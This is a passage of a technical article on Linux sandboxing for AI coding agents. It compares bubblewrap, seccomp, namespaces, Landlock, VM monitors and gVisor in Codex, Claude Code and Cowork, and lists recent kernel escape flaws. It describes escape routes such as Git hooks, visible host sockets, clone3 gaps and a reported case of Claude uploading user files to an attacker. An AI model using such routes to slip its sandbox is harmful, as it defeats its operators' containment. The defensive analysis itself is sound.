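3. The third brings back the project directory and makes it writable. If it came before the second, the empty directory would cover the project too.
4. The fourth makes the project's .git directory read-only again. Git can run scripts stored there, so the package could otherwise leave one for the developer to trigger later, outside the sandbox.
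5. The next line provides an empty directory for temporary files, a fresh /proc and a minimal set of devices.
6. The --unshare options create the user, process, IPC and network namespaces. The new network namespace contains only a loopback device, through which programs inside it can reach one another.
7. The --new-session option disconnects the tests from the developer's terminal, so that the package can't feed commands into it.

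Bubblewrap also sets no_new_privs and, by default, leaves the command with no capabilities. It can install seccomp filters, but the launcher has to supply them.

Bubblewrap's *README.md* warns that the tool is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox" and that its arguments alone determine the level of protection. Anything the launcher makes visible may offer a way out. For example, the socket of D-Bus, a messaging system for desktop programs, can let a process start commands through a service outside the sandbox. A process can still connect to the socket even if its directory is read-only. Such sockets are usually in /run, which the command above leaves visible, so a careful launcher would either cover that directory too or start from the empty file system and add only what the tests need. The choice resembles the one between a denylist and an allowlist of system calls.

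OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) documents a similar layout for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex makes the whole file system read-only by default, then makes the workspace writable and protects a few directories within it. Unless another rule hides the home directory, a command can read credentials stored there. Without network access, the command can't send them out directly, but it can print them, and the agent may then pass the output to its model.

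The .codex directory holds a project's settings for the agent. Codex made it read-only, but if a project had no such directory, a command could create one and fill it. In March 2026 OpenAI closed this gap by placing an empty device file at the missing path.

Bugs in bubblewrap can also expose the host while the sandbox is being set up. McVittie (2026) announced a fix for one in August, in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*. When earlier versions had to create a file or directory inside untrusted content, a symbolic link there could cause it to be created on the host instead. The flaw could be exploited only during setup and gave an attacker no more than the user's own rights. An agent's project directory can be untrusted content, because one command can leave links there before the next sandbox starts.

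### Cutting off the network

A launcher can deny the tests network access in two ways. It can start them in an empty network namespace, as in the command above, where the package can create an internet socket but has no route to any other machine. Or it can install a filter that stops the package from creating internet sockets.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Empty network namespace | Filter that refuses internet sockets |
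|---|---|---|
| Connect to the attacker's server | Fails | Fails |
| Test a web server that the tests have started | Works | Fails |
| Contact a host service through a visible Unix socket file | Works | Works, unless the filter refuses Unix sockets too |
| Use a network connection inherited from the launcher | Works | Works |
| Reach a flaw in the kernel's internet socket code | Possible | Not by creating a new internet socket |

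The second row matters for many JavaScript projects, whose tests start a server and send it requests. A filter can't allow these connections while refusing others, because it can't read the address. It also has to cover socketcall and io_uring, the other ways to get a socket, while the namespace covers them automatically.

However, an empty namespace still lets a process reach most of the kernel's socket code. The Copy Fail flaw needed a socket but no network. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports another such flaw, CVE-2026-80521, in the code for Unix sockets. It lets an unprivileged process in a standard container become root on the host. The kernel's developers fixed it on 6 August, but Ubuntu still listed its main kernels as vulnerable when researchers published an exploit on 22 September. A filter that refused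 Unix sockets could have blocked this attack, but it would also break many ordinary programs, such as Node.js, which uses pairs of Unix sockets to exchange data with its child processes.

Installing packages needs some network access, so neither method suits it on its own. Codex has a mode that combines them by running the command in an empty network namespace, where its only way to the internet is a small bridge to a proxy outside. The proxy can restrict connections to permitted destinations. Once the bridge is running, a filter stops the command from creating Unix sockets, which keeps it from contacting host services.

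### Root inside, an ordinary user outside

Creating most namespaces requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which an ordinary user lacks. Since Linux 3.8, however, any user can create a user namespace, and the process that does so receives every capability inside it. That process can then create the other namespaces and set up their mounts, which is how bubblewrap works without root.

Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* explains how the kernel keeps this power local. Each user namespace has a table that translates its user IDs into those of its parent. Suppose the developer has user ID 1000 and the table contains this line:

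```
0 1000 1
```

The first number is the starting ID inside the namespace, the second is the starting ID outside, and the third is the number of IDs to translate. The developer's process therefore has ID 0 inside the namespace, so it is root there. When the process opens a file, the kernel translates the ID back to 1000 before checking permissions, so the process gains no access to other users' files. Without further privileges, the developer can map only this one ID.

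Capabilities in a user namespace apply only to resources the namespace governs. The process can configure its own network or mount a temporary file system. It can't set the calendar clock, load a kernel module or mount a disk, because those operations require capabilities in the machine's initial user namespace.

A process that creates a user namespace can use kernel code that previously only an administrator could reach. With CAP_NET_ADMIN in a new network namespace, for example, an ordinary user can create firewall rules. The rules affect only that namespace, but the shared kernel processes them, so a flaw in that code can affect the whole machine. Dropping capabilities beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the process gets a complete set in the new user namespace. Setting no_new_privs doesn't prevent it either, because it only limits what a process can gain through execve.

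Ubuntu cites a Google report in which 44% of the observed exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces. In September 2026, OpenNET's *Опасные уязвимости в ядре Linux*, a Russian-language news report, described four kernel flaws that let a local user become root. Three of them required either the ability to create a user namespace or CAP_NET_ADMIN. These figures don't measure how many attacks a ban on these namespaces would prevent, since attackers could turn to flaws that need no user namespace, such as Copy Fail and the Unix socket flaw.

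The kernel can also check a capability against the wrong namespace. OSV's *CVE-2026-53075* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, describes such a mistake in the code for PPP, a protocol for dial-up and similar connections. When a process opened the PPP device, the kernel checked for CAP_NET_ADMIN in the process's own user namespace, but later operations acted on the process's current network namespace, which could belong to a different user namespace.

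### Restricting user namespaces

The simplest remedy is to forbid user namespaces. An archived version of a security guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux contains the rule *RHEL 9 must disable the use of user namespaces*, which sets the permitted number to zero. Debian's kernel has a switch that forbids them only for unprivileged users, but Debian allows them by default. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* calls the setting "a trade-off between different security risks", because bubblewrap and web browsers' sandboxes need user namespaces.

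McVittie (2024), in *Re: Linux: Disabling network namespaces*, explains the trade-off in letting ordinary users create user namespaces. If they can't, a sandbox tool has to start as root through the set-user-ID bit, and a flaw in the tool can let any local user become root. If ordinary users can create them, the tool needs no privilege, but more kernel code has to be free of flaws.

Bubblewrap's history supports the concern about set-user-ID tools. In April 2026, McVittie reported in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* that a user could take control of part of the setup in versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 if an administrator had installed them as set-user-ID. Debian lists two earlier flaws of the same kind, from 2016 and 2020. Version 0.12.0 removed support for the set-user-ID mode. Bubblewrap's developers argue that the mode is no longer worth its risk because almost all modern distributions allow unprivileged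 user namespaces.

Solar Designer (2024), in *Linux: Disabling network namespaces*, points out that exploiting many kernel flaws requires CAP_NET_ADMIN in a namespace, and that the usual advice is to disable user namespaces altogether. A narrower remedy is to forbid only new network namespaces, but forbidding them would deprive an agent's sandbox of its empty network.

Since versions 23.10 and 24.04, Ubuntu has used AppArmor to restrict user namespaces program by program. *Comment 1 for bug 2063976*, on Ubuntu's bug tracker Launchpad, explains that a program without a profile allowing user namespaces can still create one, but AppArmor then denies it privileged operations inside. Ubuntu's developers chose this because many programs handle that later error better than a refusal to create the namespace.

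Bubblewrap fits this scheme badly because it can start any program. A profile that simply allowed it would let hostile code get a user namespace by running bubblewrap, so Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* proposed shipping Ubuntu 24.04 without one. Ubuntu 25.04 includes a profile that lets bubblewrap build the sandbox but denies capabilities to the programs it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* tells Codex users on Ubuntu 24.04 to install this profile themselves, and to turn off the restriction for the whole machine only if that fails.

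The security company Qualys found three ways around Ubuntu's restriction. In one, a process starts a permitted program that can run arbitrary commands. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* doesn't count these as vulnerabilities, because a process that gets past the restriction gains only what most other distributions already allow. That is true, but the bypasses also mean that the restriction offers little protection against hostile code that can already run programs of its choice, as an npm package can. It protects better against an attacker who has taken over a single, well-confined program. The restriction also depends on AppArmor itself. OSV's *OESA-2026-3704* describes a flaw that let users remove profiles by tricking a privileged process into writing to AppArmor's control files.

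A launcher can avoid much of this conflict inside its own sandbox. It needs a user namespace once, during setup, whereas hostile code would have to create another to regain capabilities. Bubblewrap's --disable-userns option prevents that by setting the limit on user namespaces to one and then entering a nested namespace from which the command can't raise the limit. The option protects the kernel from the hostile package, but not from other programs on the machine.

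### A flag that a filter cannot read

A filter can also stop a process from creating namespaces. The clone call creates processes, and its flags determine whether it also creates new namespaces. A filter can check these flags because they are a plain number.

Docker's default profile combines the flags with the number 0x7E020000, which has a 1 at the position of each namespace flag, and keeps only the bits set in both. If the result is zero, the call asks for no new namespace and the filter allows it. A normal thread request has the flags 0x3D0F00, so the result is zero. A request for a user namespace includes 0x10000000, so the result isn't zero and the filter refuses it.

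The newer clone3 call takes its flags in a block of memory, and the filter can read only the block's address and size. It can't distinguish a request for a new thread from one for a new user namespace, so it has to allow both or refuse both. In the LWN.net discussion *clone3() + seccomp = bad*, geofft and alip (2025) point out that a supervisor can't safely make the distinction either, unless it carries out the whole operation itself.

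Docker therefore returns ENOSYS, as if the kernel had no clone3 call. The C library then falls back to clone, whose flags the filter can check. Chromium does the same in *Linux sandbox: return ENOSYS for clone3*, as does the VM monitor QEMU in Berrangé's *seccomp: block use of clone3 syscall*. Berrangé notes that this solution would need to be reconsidered if Linux ever supported a processor architecture with clone3 but not clone.

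Docker originally returned the wrong error for clone3 because runc relied on call numbers to identify calls newer than the filter. It returned ENOSYS only for calls numbered higher than any in the filter, and EPERM for other calls that the filter refused. Docker's profile already listed calls with higher numbers than clone3, so programs using the new C library received EPERM and couldn't start threads until Docker's developers added an explicit rule for clone3.

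ai-jail refuses unshare, another call that creates namespaces, but allows both clone and clone3. A comment in its code states that bubblewrap's isolation already prevents an escape through clone3. A new namespace wouldn't bring back the hidden files, but it could still open more kernel code to the hostile package. ai-jail's filter doesn't prevent that, so the protection has to come from another setting, such as --disable-userns.

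### A sandbox inside a container

Developers often run a coding agent in a Docker container, and the agent may then try to run each command in bubblewrap. Bubblewrap needs to create namespaces, mount directories and change the file system root. Docker's default profile blocks unshare, mount, pivot_root and any clone call that would create a namespace, so bubblewrap fails before the command starts.

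The user can resolve the conflict in several ways:

| Change | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Run the container without Docker's filter | Everything in the container can use the refused calls, including io_uring |
| Give the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Docker's filter allows the namespace and mount calls, and root in the container gains many other powers |
| Add only the calls that bubblewrap needs to a custom profile | The hostile package may be able to create user namespaces too |
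| Turn off the inner sandbox | The tests can reach everything in the container, including any credentials the agent keeps there |
| Replace bubblewrap with Landlock and a filter | The tests get no separate view of files, processes or networks |

The first option is the easiest to find because Docker's documentation gives a command for it, and its example creates a user namespace. But it is a poor defence against a hostile package, because it weakens the boundary between the container and the host to strengthen one inside the container. If the container holds only the project and no credentials, turning off the inner sandbox gives up less protection. Landlock can still keep the tests from reading the agent's own keys if those are in the container.

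Even without Docker's filter, bubblewrap may be unable to mount a fresh /proc. Codex has an option to skip this mount in restrictive containers. The tests then run with the container's /proc, which can reveal the command lines of the agent and other processes.

The same conflict arises between containers and the restrictions on the host. Ubuntu recommended a stricter AppArmor setting to prevent one of the bypasses Qualys had found, and its newer versions turn the setting on by default. In *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a discussion on the Linux Containers forum, users of the container manager Incus reported that the package manager apt hung in containers on Ubuntu 26.04 hosts. In April 2026, Stéphane Graber changed the Incus packages he publishes so that they turn the setting off. LXD, a container manager from Ubuntu's developer, Canonical, also turns it off when it starts. One user objected that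 the official solution was "to just turn off security". One reply was that the setting is off in all other distributions and breaks nearly every container manager of this kind. But the setting applies to the whole machine, so turning it off also removes the protection from processes unrelated to containers.

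## Where the layers are placed in agent products

Filters, dropped capabilities, no_new_privs and namespaces protect different things depending on which process they confine and which kernel enforces them. Agent products use them in three places:

| Place | Process they confine | Kernel that enforces them | What they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's machine | The agent's command | Host kernel | The user's files and programs, and the host kernel |
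| Inside a VM | The agent's command | Guest kernel | The guest kernel and other things in the VM |
| Around the VM monitor | The monitor | Host kernel | The host, after an attacker has taken over the monitor |

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code confine commands on the user's machine, while Claude Cowork confines them inside a VM. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are VM monitors that restrict their own processes on the host.

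### A test run in Codex

Suppose Codex runs `npm test` on the developer's Linux machine. By default it can write only in the workspace and has no network access, and it asks the user before going further. The sandbox covers every program that Codex starts, including package managers and test runners, as OpenAI explains. The command goes through four steps, which OpenAI documents:

1. Codex starts a helper program, codex-linux-sandbox. The helper looks for bubblewrap but ignores any copy in the current directory, where a hostile project could have put a fake one. If it finds none, it uses a copy built into Codex.
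2. Bubblewrap creates user, process and network namespaces. It makes the file system read-only, apart from the workspace.
3. The helper starts again inside the namespaces, sets no_new_privs and installs a seccomp filter.
4. The helper starts `npm test`, which inherits all these restrictions and passes them on to the hostile package.

The helper sets no_new_privs only after starting bubblewrap because some machines install bubblewrap as a set-user-ID program.

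The code of Zerobox, a separate sandbox project based on Codex's, contains the filter's rules. With the network off, the filter refuses 19 calls outright and restricts socket and socketpair by address family. The rules change with the network setting:

| Attempt by the tests | Network off | Network through Codex's proxy | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a local web server | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
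| Create a pair of connected Unix sockets | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Connect to a host service through a new Unix socket | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Create an AF_ALG socket, which Copy Fail needed | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Use ptrace or io_uring | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

Everything in the last column is allowed because the helper installs no filter when network access is unrestricted. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, access is unrestricted when a user turns it on without also turning on the proxy, which is off by default. The namespaces still protect the files, but the hostile package can use io_uring and AF_ALG sockets. Downloading a package requires neither, so the helper could still block both.

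Even with the network off, Codex's filter mainly restricts networking. Its denylist is less than half as long as ai-jail's, and it allows the keyring calls that Docker, ai-jail and Rustbox block. Codex relies on namespaces and missing capabilities to stop the package from mounting file systems or loading kernel modules.

Some rules have changed because they broke tools or left gaps. In December 2025, OpenAI's developers allowed sendmsg and recvmsg again because one of Codex's own tools needed them. OpenAI argued that keeping a dangerous file descriptor out of the sandbox was better than refusing the calls that use it. In April 2026, the developers blocked the two calls that read and write another process's memory. Otherwise, a hostile package could have tampered with the bridge that carries its traffic to the proxy, since the package and the bridge run under the same user account.

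#### Landlock as a fallback

Codex can use Landlock instead of bubblewrap, but only if the user selects it. OpenAI recorded at the time that an earlier version switched to Landlock automatically when the kernel blocked the creation of user namespaces. The current version warns the user at startup if bubblewrap can't create these namespaces.

The Landlock rules let a command read every file but write only to the workspace and /dev/null. If the user's policy also hides some files, Codex can enforce it with bubblewrap but not with Landlock. For example, bubblewrap can cover every .env file, where developers often keep passwords.

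Older kernels support fewer Landlock rules. The sample code in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page leaves out rules that the kernel doesn't support, and the Codex fallback does the same. The fallback stops with an error only if the kernel enforces none of the rules, so on an older kernel the command can run with weaker protection than the code specifies.

### The same test run in Claude Code

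Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can read files outside the workspace but can't write to them. Its network traffic goes through a relay to a proxy outside the sandbox, which restricts the domains the command can reach. The hostile package can therefore read the developer's credentials but can't send them directly to a server that the proxy doesn't allow.

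Anthropic describes the seccomp filter as an optional addition that blocks Unix sockets. Without it, the package could contact any host service whose socket file is visible in the sandbox. Under Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows PC, one such service can start Windows programs. Anthropic says the sandbox blocks this because it depends on a Unix socket.

The filter also blocks useful services. Apache Magpie's developers gave sandboxed commands access to the directories that hold the sockets of GPG's key agent, which is used to sign commits. Signing still failed because the filter blocked the creation of any Unix socket, though a test with an internet socket succeeded. The filter can't make an exception for one service because it can't read a socket's path. On macOS, where Claude Code uses a different sandbox, the user can allow a single socket by its path.

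#### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands. The agent's file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore does not consider this sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. Users can instead run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a VM or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which also uses bubblewrap.

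The sandbox runtime protects files that could run code later, such as Git's hook scripts. On Linux, it builds the list of these files only once, at launch. If the agent then clones another repository, a hostile package can change that repository's hooks, which may run when the developer next uses Git there. Anthropic recommends checking what an unattended session has created.

If bubblewrap or the relay is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and, by default, runs commands without the sandbox. The agent keeps working, but the user has to notice the warning. Codex reduces the problem by including its own copy of bubblewrap. On the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which can't create the necessary namespaces, Codex refuses to run commands that need the sandbox.

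A user can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns about exempting `git commit` to make signing work. Some projects keep their hook scripts among the ordinary project files, where a sandboxed command can change them. The hostile package could edit such a script during the tests, and the next commit would then run it outside the sandbox.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

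Cowork's users do office work, and many can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. Two work outside the guest kernel and would still work if hostile code gained root in the VM. The guest kernel enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps minimal because the outer two provide the rest of the isolation.

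Anthropic names "vsock + hypervisor boundary" as the protection for the user's workspace in this design. Vsock is the socket connection between a VM and its host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists three restrictions that the VM itself enforces: network filtering, system call limits and a separate user account for each session. These five measures are probably among the six.

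If the hostile package takes over the guest kernel, it can remove its own seccomp filter, switch to another session's account and change the VM's network rules. It still can't read the developer's home directory, because the host never shared it with the VM. The host can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The host has to resolve symbolic links before it checks whether a path is permitted, because a link inside a shared folder could otherwise lead to a file elsewhere on the host.

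#### What Pluto Security found inside

In March 2026 Pluto Security examined the disk image and logs of Cowork's VM on a Mac. The VM had no firewall rules and no AppArmor profiles written for Cowork. Its main service, coworkd, ran as root without no_new_privs. Pluto Security concluded from this that coworkd and every process it started had full privileges in the VM, and that the VM was the real security boundary.

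That conclusion does not extend to the agent's commands. Pluto Security itself found that each session had its own user account. In simonw's report from January, a command ran under an ordinary user ID with no_new_privs set and two seccomp filters attached. Cowork evidently left its own service unrestricted but confined the commands the service started.

Pluto Security also tested the network from inside the VM, where the name lookup tool dig failed with "operation not permitted" when it tried to create a socket. Pluto Security took this to mean that gVisor blocked all network sockets. But programs in the VM reach Cowork's proxy through a local network port, which also requires a socket, so the block can't have covered all sockets. A seccomp filter would produce the same error, and the January report is evidence that the commands ran under such filters.

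#### Moving the agent loop out of the VM

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the runtime that carries out the model's tool calls) ran inside the VM along with the commands. No part of Cowork outside the VM could exempt Claude from the rules. Claude Code, by contrast, has a process outside its sandbox that can run a command without restrictions, and a misleading prompt or a careless approval might cause it to do so.

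This design made Cowork unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem. It also moved local MCP servers there, partly because some need to communicate with other programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic described the change in an article that was newly published when Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* noted that some organisations were still waiting to move to the new design.

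Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because commands and code still run in the VM. This is right for the hostile npm package, whose install hook and tests still run there. The change matters more if an attacker misleads the model, because Claude's file tools and web requests now run on the host. The desktop application checks them against the user's permissions, and a mistake in those checks could expose files that the VM would have kept out of reach. Browser and desktop control already ran outside the VM before the change.

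If the VM fails, Cowork reports "workspace unavailable" and continues with only file and web tools, rather than running shell commands on the host. This is safer than Claude Code's default of running commands without a sandbox, and it is practical for Cowork because much of its work needs no commands.

#### Sessions in the cloud

By October 2026, Cowork ran new sessions in the cloud by default and kept the local VM only for existing desktop installations. In the cloud, the agent loop and the commands share a sandbox that Anthropic destroys after the session. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all network traffic. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, while longer-lasting credentials for connected services stay outside. The agent has to request files from the user's computer through the desktop application.

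Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. Each task starts with a setup phase that has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent phase starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network. This keeps both from a hostile package that acts only during the tests. An install hook that runs during setup can still use the secrets and the network, so the division works best if the dependencies installed then are trustworthy.

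### Filters around the VM monitor

Hostile code that controls the guest kernel can send malformed requests to the VM's emulated devices. If the monitor's code for a virtual disk has an exploitable flaw, the attacker can take over the monitor and make system calls directly to the host kernel. A seccomp filter on the monitor can still protect the host after the VM boundary has failed.

Firecracker is a monitor for microVMs. Firecracker's documentation describes separate filters for three kinds of thread:

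- The API thread runs a small web server, through which other programs configure the VM. It installs its filter just before the server starts.
- The main thread manages the VM and its emulated devices. It installs its filter just before the guest's code begins to run.
- Each virtual-processor thread runs the guest's code on a physical processor. It also installs its filter just before that code begins.

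Each filter allows only the system calls and arguments that Firecracker needs. A virtual-processor thread, for example, spends most of its time running guest code through an ioctl request to the kernel. Its filter can allow that request and refuse the many other ioctl requests.

#### The jailer

Firecracker comes with a second program, the jailer, which restricts the monitor before it starts. The jailer begins as root and takes these steps:

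1. It creates a directory for the VM and copies the Firecracker program into it.
2. It puts the process into control groups, which can limit its use of processor time and memory.
3. It creates a mount namespace in which the new directory is the top of the file system. It can also put the process into separate process and network namespaces.
4. It adds the few device files that Firecracker needs, including the one for the kernel's virtualisation feature.
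5. It switches to an ordinary user account and starts Firecracker, which later installs its own filters.

An attacker who takes over the monitor would therefore have only an ordinary account, a nearly empty file system and a short list of permitted system calls. If the operator gives each VM a different account, file permissions also protect the other VMs' files. Codex applies the same kinds of restriction to `npm test`, but here the hostile package has to break out of the VM before it reaches them.

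#### Cloud Hypervisor

Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor, has separate threads for the main program, the web server and the virtual processors, as Firecracker does, but it also has threads for virtual devices such as disks and network cards. According to its documentation, each kind of thread has a limited job and therefore gets a different filter. Firecracker's main thread handles the devices itself, so its filter has to allow the system calls that all of them need.

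Separate filters don't completely isolate the threads, however, because threads in one process share memory. An attacker who controls a device thread might change data that another thread uses, and so cause that thread to make a system call that the device thread's own filter blocks. Running each device in its own process would isolate them better.

Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both turn their filters on by default. Cloud Hypervisor lets developers log forbidden calls instead of stopping the program. Firecracker lets advanced users supply their own filter, but its documentation warns that a mistake can stop the monitor abruptly or remove the protection. Firecracker's debug and experimental builds have no default filters, and the project doesn't intend them for production use.

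#### Why a monitor can have a stricter filter than an agent

A monitor is one program whose developers know what it does, so they can build the filter along with the code and test the two together. Firecracker includes its default filter in the finished program, so an update changes both at once. An agent's filter, by contrast, has to suit tools that its developers can't predict.

Even a monitor's filter depends on the C library. Firecracker's experimental glibc builds have no default filters, and its documentation suggests that users can supply their own. A single custom filter is harder to write for a coding agent, because one task may involve several C libraries.

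A monitor also does its most varied work before the guest starts. It opens the disk image, sets up memory and connects the network while no hostile code is running. After that, the filter can refuse system calls that only the setup needed. An agent's sandbox has no equivalent phase, because installing packages and starting new programs are part of the agent's task.

Killing a process for making a forbidden syscall is more reasonable for a VM monitor than for an agent's command, which may only be testing for an optional feature. A monitor should never make a forbidden call in normal use, so such a call means either a bug in the filter or an attack. Cloud Hypervisor's filters kill the whole process in that case, which also stops the VM.

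### gVisor, between a container and a VM

Like a VM, gVisor keeps hostile code away from the host kernel's system calls, but it doesn't run a complete guest operating system. A process called the Sentry answers the calls, using its own versions of file handling, memory management and networking. When the hostile package calls openat, the Sentry looks for the file in the sandbox's file system. It contacts the host only if it needs something it doesn't already have.

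Shayon's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* compares sandboxes by how much of the kernel's internal data they share. Unlike ordinary containers, gVisor and microVMs give the sandbox a separate kernel. With a microVM, the processor also helps enforce the boundary.

The Sentry needs its seccomp filter for the same reason Firecracker does. An attacker who takes over the Sentry must still exploit another flaw, in the code that handles the syscalls the filter allows, to take over the host.

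As Perot explains, gVisor builds this filter when the Sentry starts. The filter's contents depend on how gVisor intercepts calls and which features the operator has chosen. Direct use of the host's network, access to a graphics card and performance profiling all need extra calls, so each weakens the filter. Some rules also check that a call uses one of the file descriptors the Sentry is supposed to have.

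Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in claude.ai, its chat product. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, where there are no files from the user's own computer to protect. The main risks are that one customer's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's internal systems.

### Leaving out the inner layers

Some products put few restrictions on the code inside a VM or gVisor. Pluto Security called the root account and missing seccomp filter in Claude Managed Agents "a deliberate architectural choice, not a misconfiguration", because gVisor was the security boundary. Docker Sandboxes run each coding agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers, covering the hypervisor, network, Docker Engine, workspace and credentials, and none is a system call filter inside the VM.

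The best reason for this choice is that many agents need broad powers to do their work. An agent with root can install system packages, and one with its own Docker Engine can build and test containers, which involves creating namespaces and mounting file systems. A filter that refused the system calls for these operations would prevent useful work to protect a temporary system that the operator can delete.

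Inner layers also can't stop an attacker who already controls the guest kernel, so a designer may prefer to work on protections outside it. Pluto Security's network tests in Managed Agents support this. The agent was root but couldn't get around the proxy. When the researchers removed the proxy settings, name lookups failed, and a firewall outside the sandbox blocked direct connections. The credentials that users had stored in Anthropic's vault were also kept outside the sandbox. A filter inside gVisor would have added little to the protection of the network or the credentials.

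Pluto Security goes further and calls seccomp redundant there. That is an overstatement, because an inner filter could still keep hostile code away from the parts of the Sentry that a task doesn't need, as it does with an ordinary kernel. A filter could protect the guest kernel in a VM in the same way, and an attacker who gains root in the guest also gets more direct access to the emulated devices.

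Inner layers matter most when hostile code shares the sandbox with something valuable. OpenAI recommends running Codex in a development container with Codex's own sandbox turned off only for trusted projects, because a malicious project could steal the credentials that Codex keeps in the container.

Cowork's local VM has a similar weakness because its security proxy runs inside the VM. Anthropic added the proxy, which accepts only that VM's own session token, after a researcher showed that Claude could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. If the agent's commands ran as root, the hostile package could tamper with the proxy or try to read the token from its memory. The separate user accounts and no_new_privs make that harder, although Anthropic relies on the VM to protect the rest of the computer. In Managed Agents, the equivalent proxy is outside the sandbox, so Anthropic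 can give the agent root without exposing the proxy to it.

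## The argument for putting the VM boundary first

Designers who rest the main guarantee on a virtual machine, as Anthropic does in Cowork, rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The kernel that enforces filters, capabilities and namespaces is the same one the agent's code calls. A serious flaw in it can remove all these layers at once.
2. A useful agent needs many system calls, so much of the kernel's code stays reachable.
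3. People keep finding exploitable flaws in that code.
4. A VM adds a second kernel and gives hostile code a narrower interface to the host.

According to this argument, the guarantee should rest on the VM boundary, with the other layers as support. The evidence against relying on a shared kernel is strong. Most of the dispute is about the VM, because VM monitors and the kernel's own virtualisation code have flaws too.

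### One kernel enforces every layer

The kernel keeps each process's user ID, capability sets, namespaces and filters in its own memory. If a flaw lets the hostile npm package write to that memory, the package can change all of them. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) state the principle as "Compromise of kernel breaks isolation".

With some flaws, the package wouldn't need to touch those records. With Copy Fail, for example, it could alter the host's cached copy of a program, and the host would later run that copy outside any sandbox.

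However, the package first has to reach the flawed code, and a filter that refuses the necessary call or a missing capability can stop it before then. The layers fail together only if none of them blocks the route to the flaw, so it matters how much of the kernel a sandbox has to leave open.

### Why an agent's filter has to be permissive

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why Amazon built its own VM monitor for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. Customers can upload any Linux program, so Amazon can't know in advance which system calls the program will make. The developer of a coding agent can't know this about the programs the agent will run either.

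Amazon originally ran each customer's programs in containers, inside a VM that only that customer used. Its engineers found it hard to pack programs efficiently into VMs of fixed size. They also disliked trading security against compatibility, because each system call that a container's filter blocks leaves less of the kernel to attack but may break a program that needs the call. Giving each program its own guest kernel removed this tradeoff, because the guest kernel can offer every feature without exposing more of the host.

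A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, according to Agache and colleagues. They cite Tsai and others, who found that a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needed 224 system calls and 52 different ioctl requests. That Ubuntu release is more than ten years old, but today's default filters are still permissive. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 361 calls that the default profile in Docker 29.5.2 allows unconditionally, including variants for 32-bit programs.

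The number of permitted calls may make filters look weaker than they are. Agache and colleagues cite work by Li and others, who found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code. If so, blocking rarely used calls should prevent access to a disproportionate share of the bugs. But a common call can reach rarely used code. For example, almost every program uses the socket call, but few use the socket family that contained Copy Fail.

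A filter can be much stricter when a program's needs are known. Chrome runs its renderer, the process that displays web pages, in a sandbox that blocks almost every kernel flaw, according to Jaeyoung Chung, whose account of a new flaw appears in *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (Schaumann, 2026). An agent's package manager, compiler and test suite could not all run under a filter that strict.

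### The kernel flaws of April to July 2026

Copy Fail was the first of a series of flaws that let an ordinary user become root. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has 13 entries up to early August, and for 12 of them exploit code was public. The table covers the flaws up to the end of July:

| Public by | Flaw | Affected part of Linux | Reachable from a default container? |
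|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail | Sockets for the kernel's encryption code | Yes, until Docker changed its profiles |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284) | IPsec, which encrypts network traffic | Disputed |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43500) | RxRPC, a network protocol | Yes, according to one vendor |
| 13 May | Fragnesia | A variant of Dirty Frag | Unclear |
| 19 May | Dirty Decrypt | RxRPC | Unclear |
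| 20 May | PinTheft | RDS, a network protocol | Unclear |
| 24 May | DirtyClone | Network packet buffers | Unclear |
| 28 May | CIFSwitch | Tools for Windows file sharing | Unclear |
| 30 June | pedit COW | Network traffic control | Probably not |
| 3 July | Bad Epoll | Waiting for events | Yes |
| 4 and 16 July | IPv6 Frag Escape and Frag Gap | Building of outgoing network packets | Unclear |
| 6 July | Januscape | KVM, which runs virtual machines | No |
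| 22 July | RefluXFS | The XFS file system | Unclear |
| 28 July | OVSwrap | Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch | Unclear |

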